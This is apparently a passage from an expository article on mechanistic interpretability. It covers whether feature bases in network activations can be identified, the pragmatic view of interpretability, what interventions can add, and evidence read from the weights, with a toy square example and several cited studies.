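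*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses information about which latent features affect which observed variables, and needs neither labels nor a linear model. With three observed variables, the sets of features affecting each one can overlap like the circles of a Venn diagram, giving seven regions. The theorem separates the features in each region from those in the others, but features in the same region may still blend. If the pattern of dependencies is diverse enough, every feature is identifiable. In training, the method only needs a penalty that favours fewer dependencies.

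If every coordinate of a layer responds to every feature, the Venn diagram has a single region and the theorem cannot separate any of the features. The theorem also requires the map to send different codes to different data points across the whole code space, which excludes layers with more features than dimensions.

### Is a useful basis enough?

Some researchers would accept a basis because it works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a representation that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, and allows that one concept may have many such representations. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, the pragmatic position that Nanda and others set out in 2025 judges interpretability by success on measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal.

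How unique the basis must be also depends on the task. According to Joshi and colleagues, a yes-or-no classifier works equally well after any invertible linear change of basis. Steering may need only the right subspace for a group of related concepts. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual features.

A biological example supports the pragmatic view. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from the activations of a model of cell images, whether an experiment had disabled a particular gene, and tested it on batches not used in training. The classifier used decision trees, which split the data one coordinate at a time, so its accuracy depended on the basis. For the gene MTOR, it scored 0.679 with a random rotation and 0.705 with the ICA basis, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ICA basis was more useful for this purpose whether or not its directions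 were biologically real.

The reason to demand more is that a basis can succeed on current data for reasons that stop holding. In the square, suppose the true features lie along the axes and x₁ is later limited to values between 0 and 0.1. This changes only one feature in the true basis but both features in the diagonal basis, where the codes no longer fill the diamond, so a rule based on either diagonal feature may fail. Joshi and colleagues cite classifiers built on SAE features that failed when the data changed. They argue that success on a task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed on the same task but fail elsewhere.

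However, nobody can check a language model's features against a list of true ones, so requiring ground truth would rule out almost every claim about them. Joshi and colleagues propose asking instead what the available interactions can distinguish. For example, a magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. On this view, researchers should state which alternatives their evidence excludes. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, though some of the wording may only reflect convention.

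### What interventions can add

Interventions can distinguish bases that fit the data equally well. Suppose the next layer of a network receives a point from the square and computes

r = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

In the diagonal basis, the network's output equals max(0, 2s₁) + max(0, 2s₂), so each feature contributes separately. Raising s₁ from 0 to 0.5 adds 1 to the output, whether s₂ is 0 or 0.5. The features interact in the axis basis, where raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 2 when x₂ is 0 but only 1 when x₂ is 1. The network therefore uses the diagonal basis, regardless of how the data were generated. If the data came from independent features along the axes, the true basis differs from the one the network uses.

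Steering along an axis also changes the output, so a successful intervention does not by itself confirm a basis. The evidence in this example comes from comparing how the features combine under each basis. Joshi and colleagues make a related point about refusals. If adding a direction to a model's activations makes it refuse requests, the experiment shows only that the direction can control refusal on the prompts tested. The model may have other routes to refusal, and the direction may not work against new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

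Interventions can also fail to identify a unique basis. If the next layer computed x₁² + x₂², which equals 2s₁² + 2s₂², the features would contribute separately in both bases and in every rotation of them. If it computed a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, they would do so in every basis. Neither output would favor one of these bases over the other, just as a circular cloud of data would not. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) separates the immediate effect of a direction into causal capacity, responsiveness to the concept and alignment with it, so a weak effect need not mean that the direction is wrong.

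The weights offer more direct evidence. In the example, the next layer's weight vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so a researcher could read the diagonals from them without any data. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) takes this approach with real SAE features. It predicts what a feature does from its interactions with the model's weights, then tests the prediction by removing the feature. Descriptions based on the texts that activate a feature cannot show what removing it would change.

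Experiments on activations can show which directions a network uses, but getting evidence about the variables behind the data requires changing those variables. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes a 2023 proof that, for linear models of causally related variables, one perfect intervention on each variable is enough to identify them all and, in the worst case, necessary. For text, such an intervention would mean changing one concept while letting the others respond as they normally would, which is hard to guarantee for even one concept.

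Testing how features combine also takes a lot of work. A dictionary of 131,072 atoms has about 8.6 billion pairs, and each pair could interact differently in different texts. Geometry can reduce the work by narrowing the candidates to a few bases. In the square example, infinitely many bases fit the data, but the volume criterion leaves only one for each assumed polytope. Four measurements of the next layer's output are enough to show that the axis features interact.
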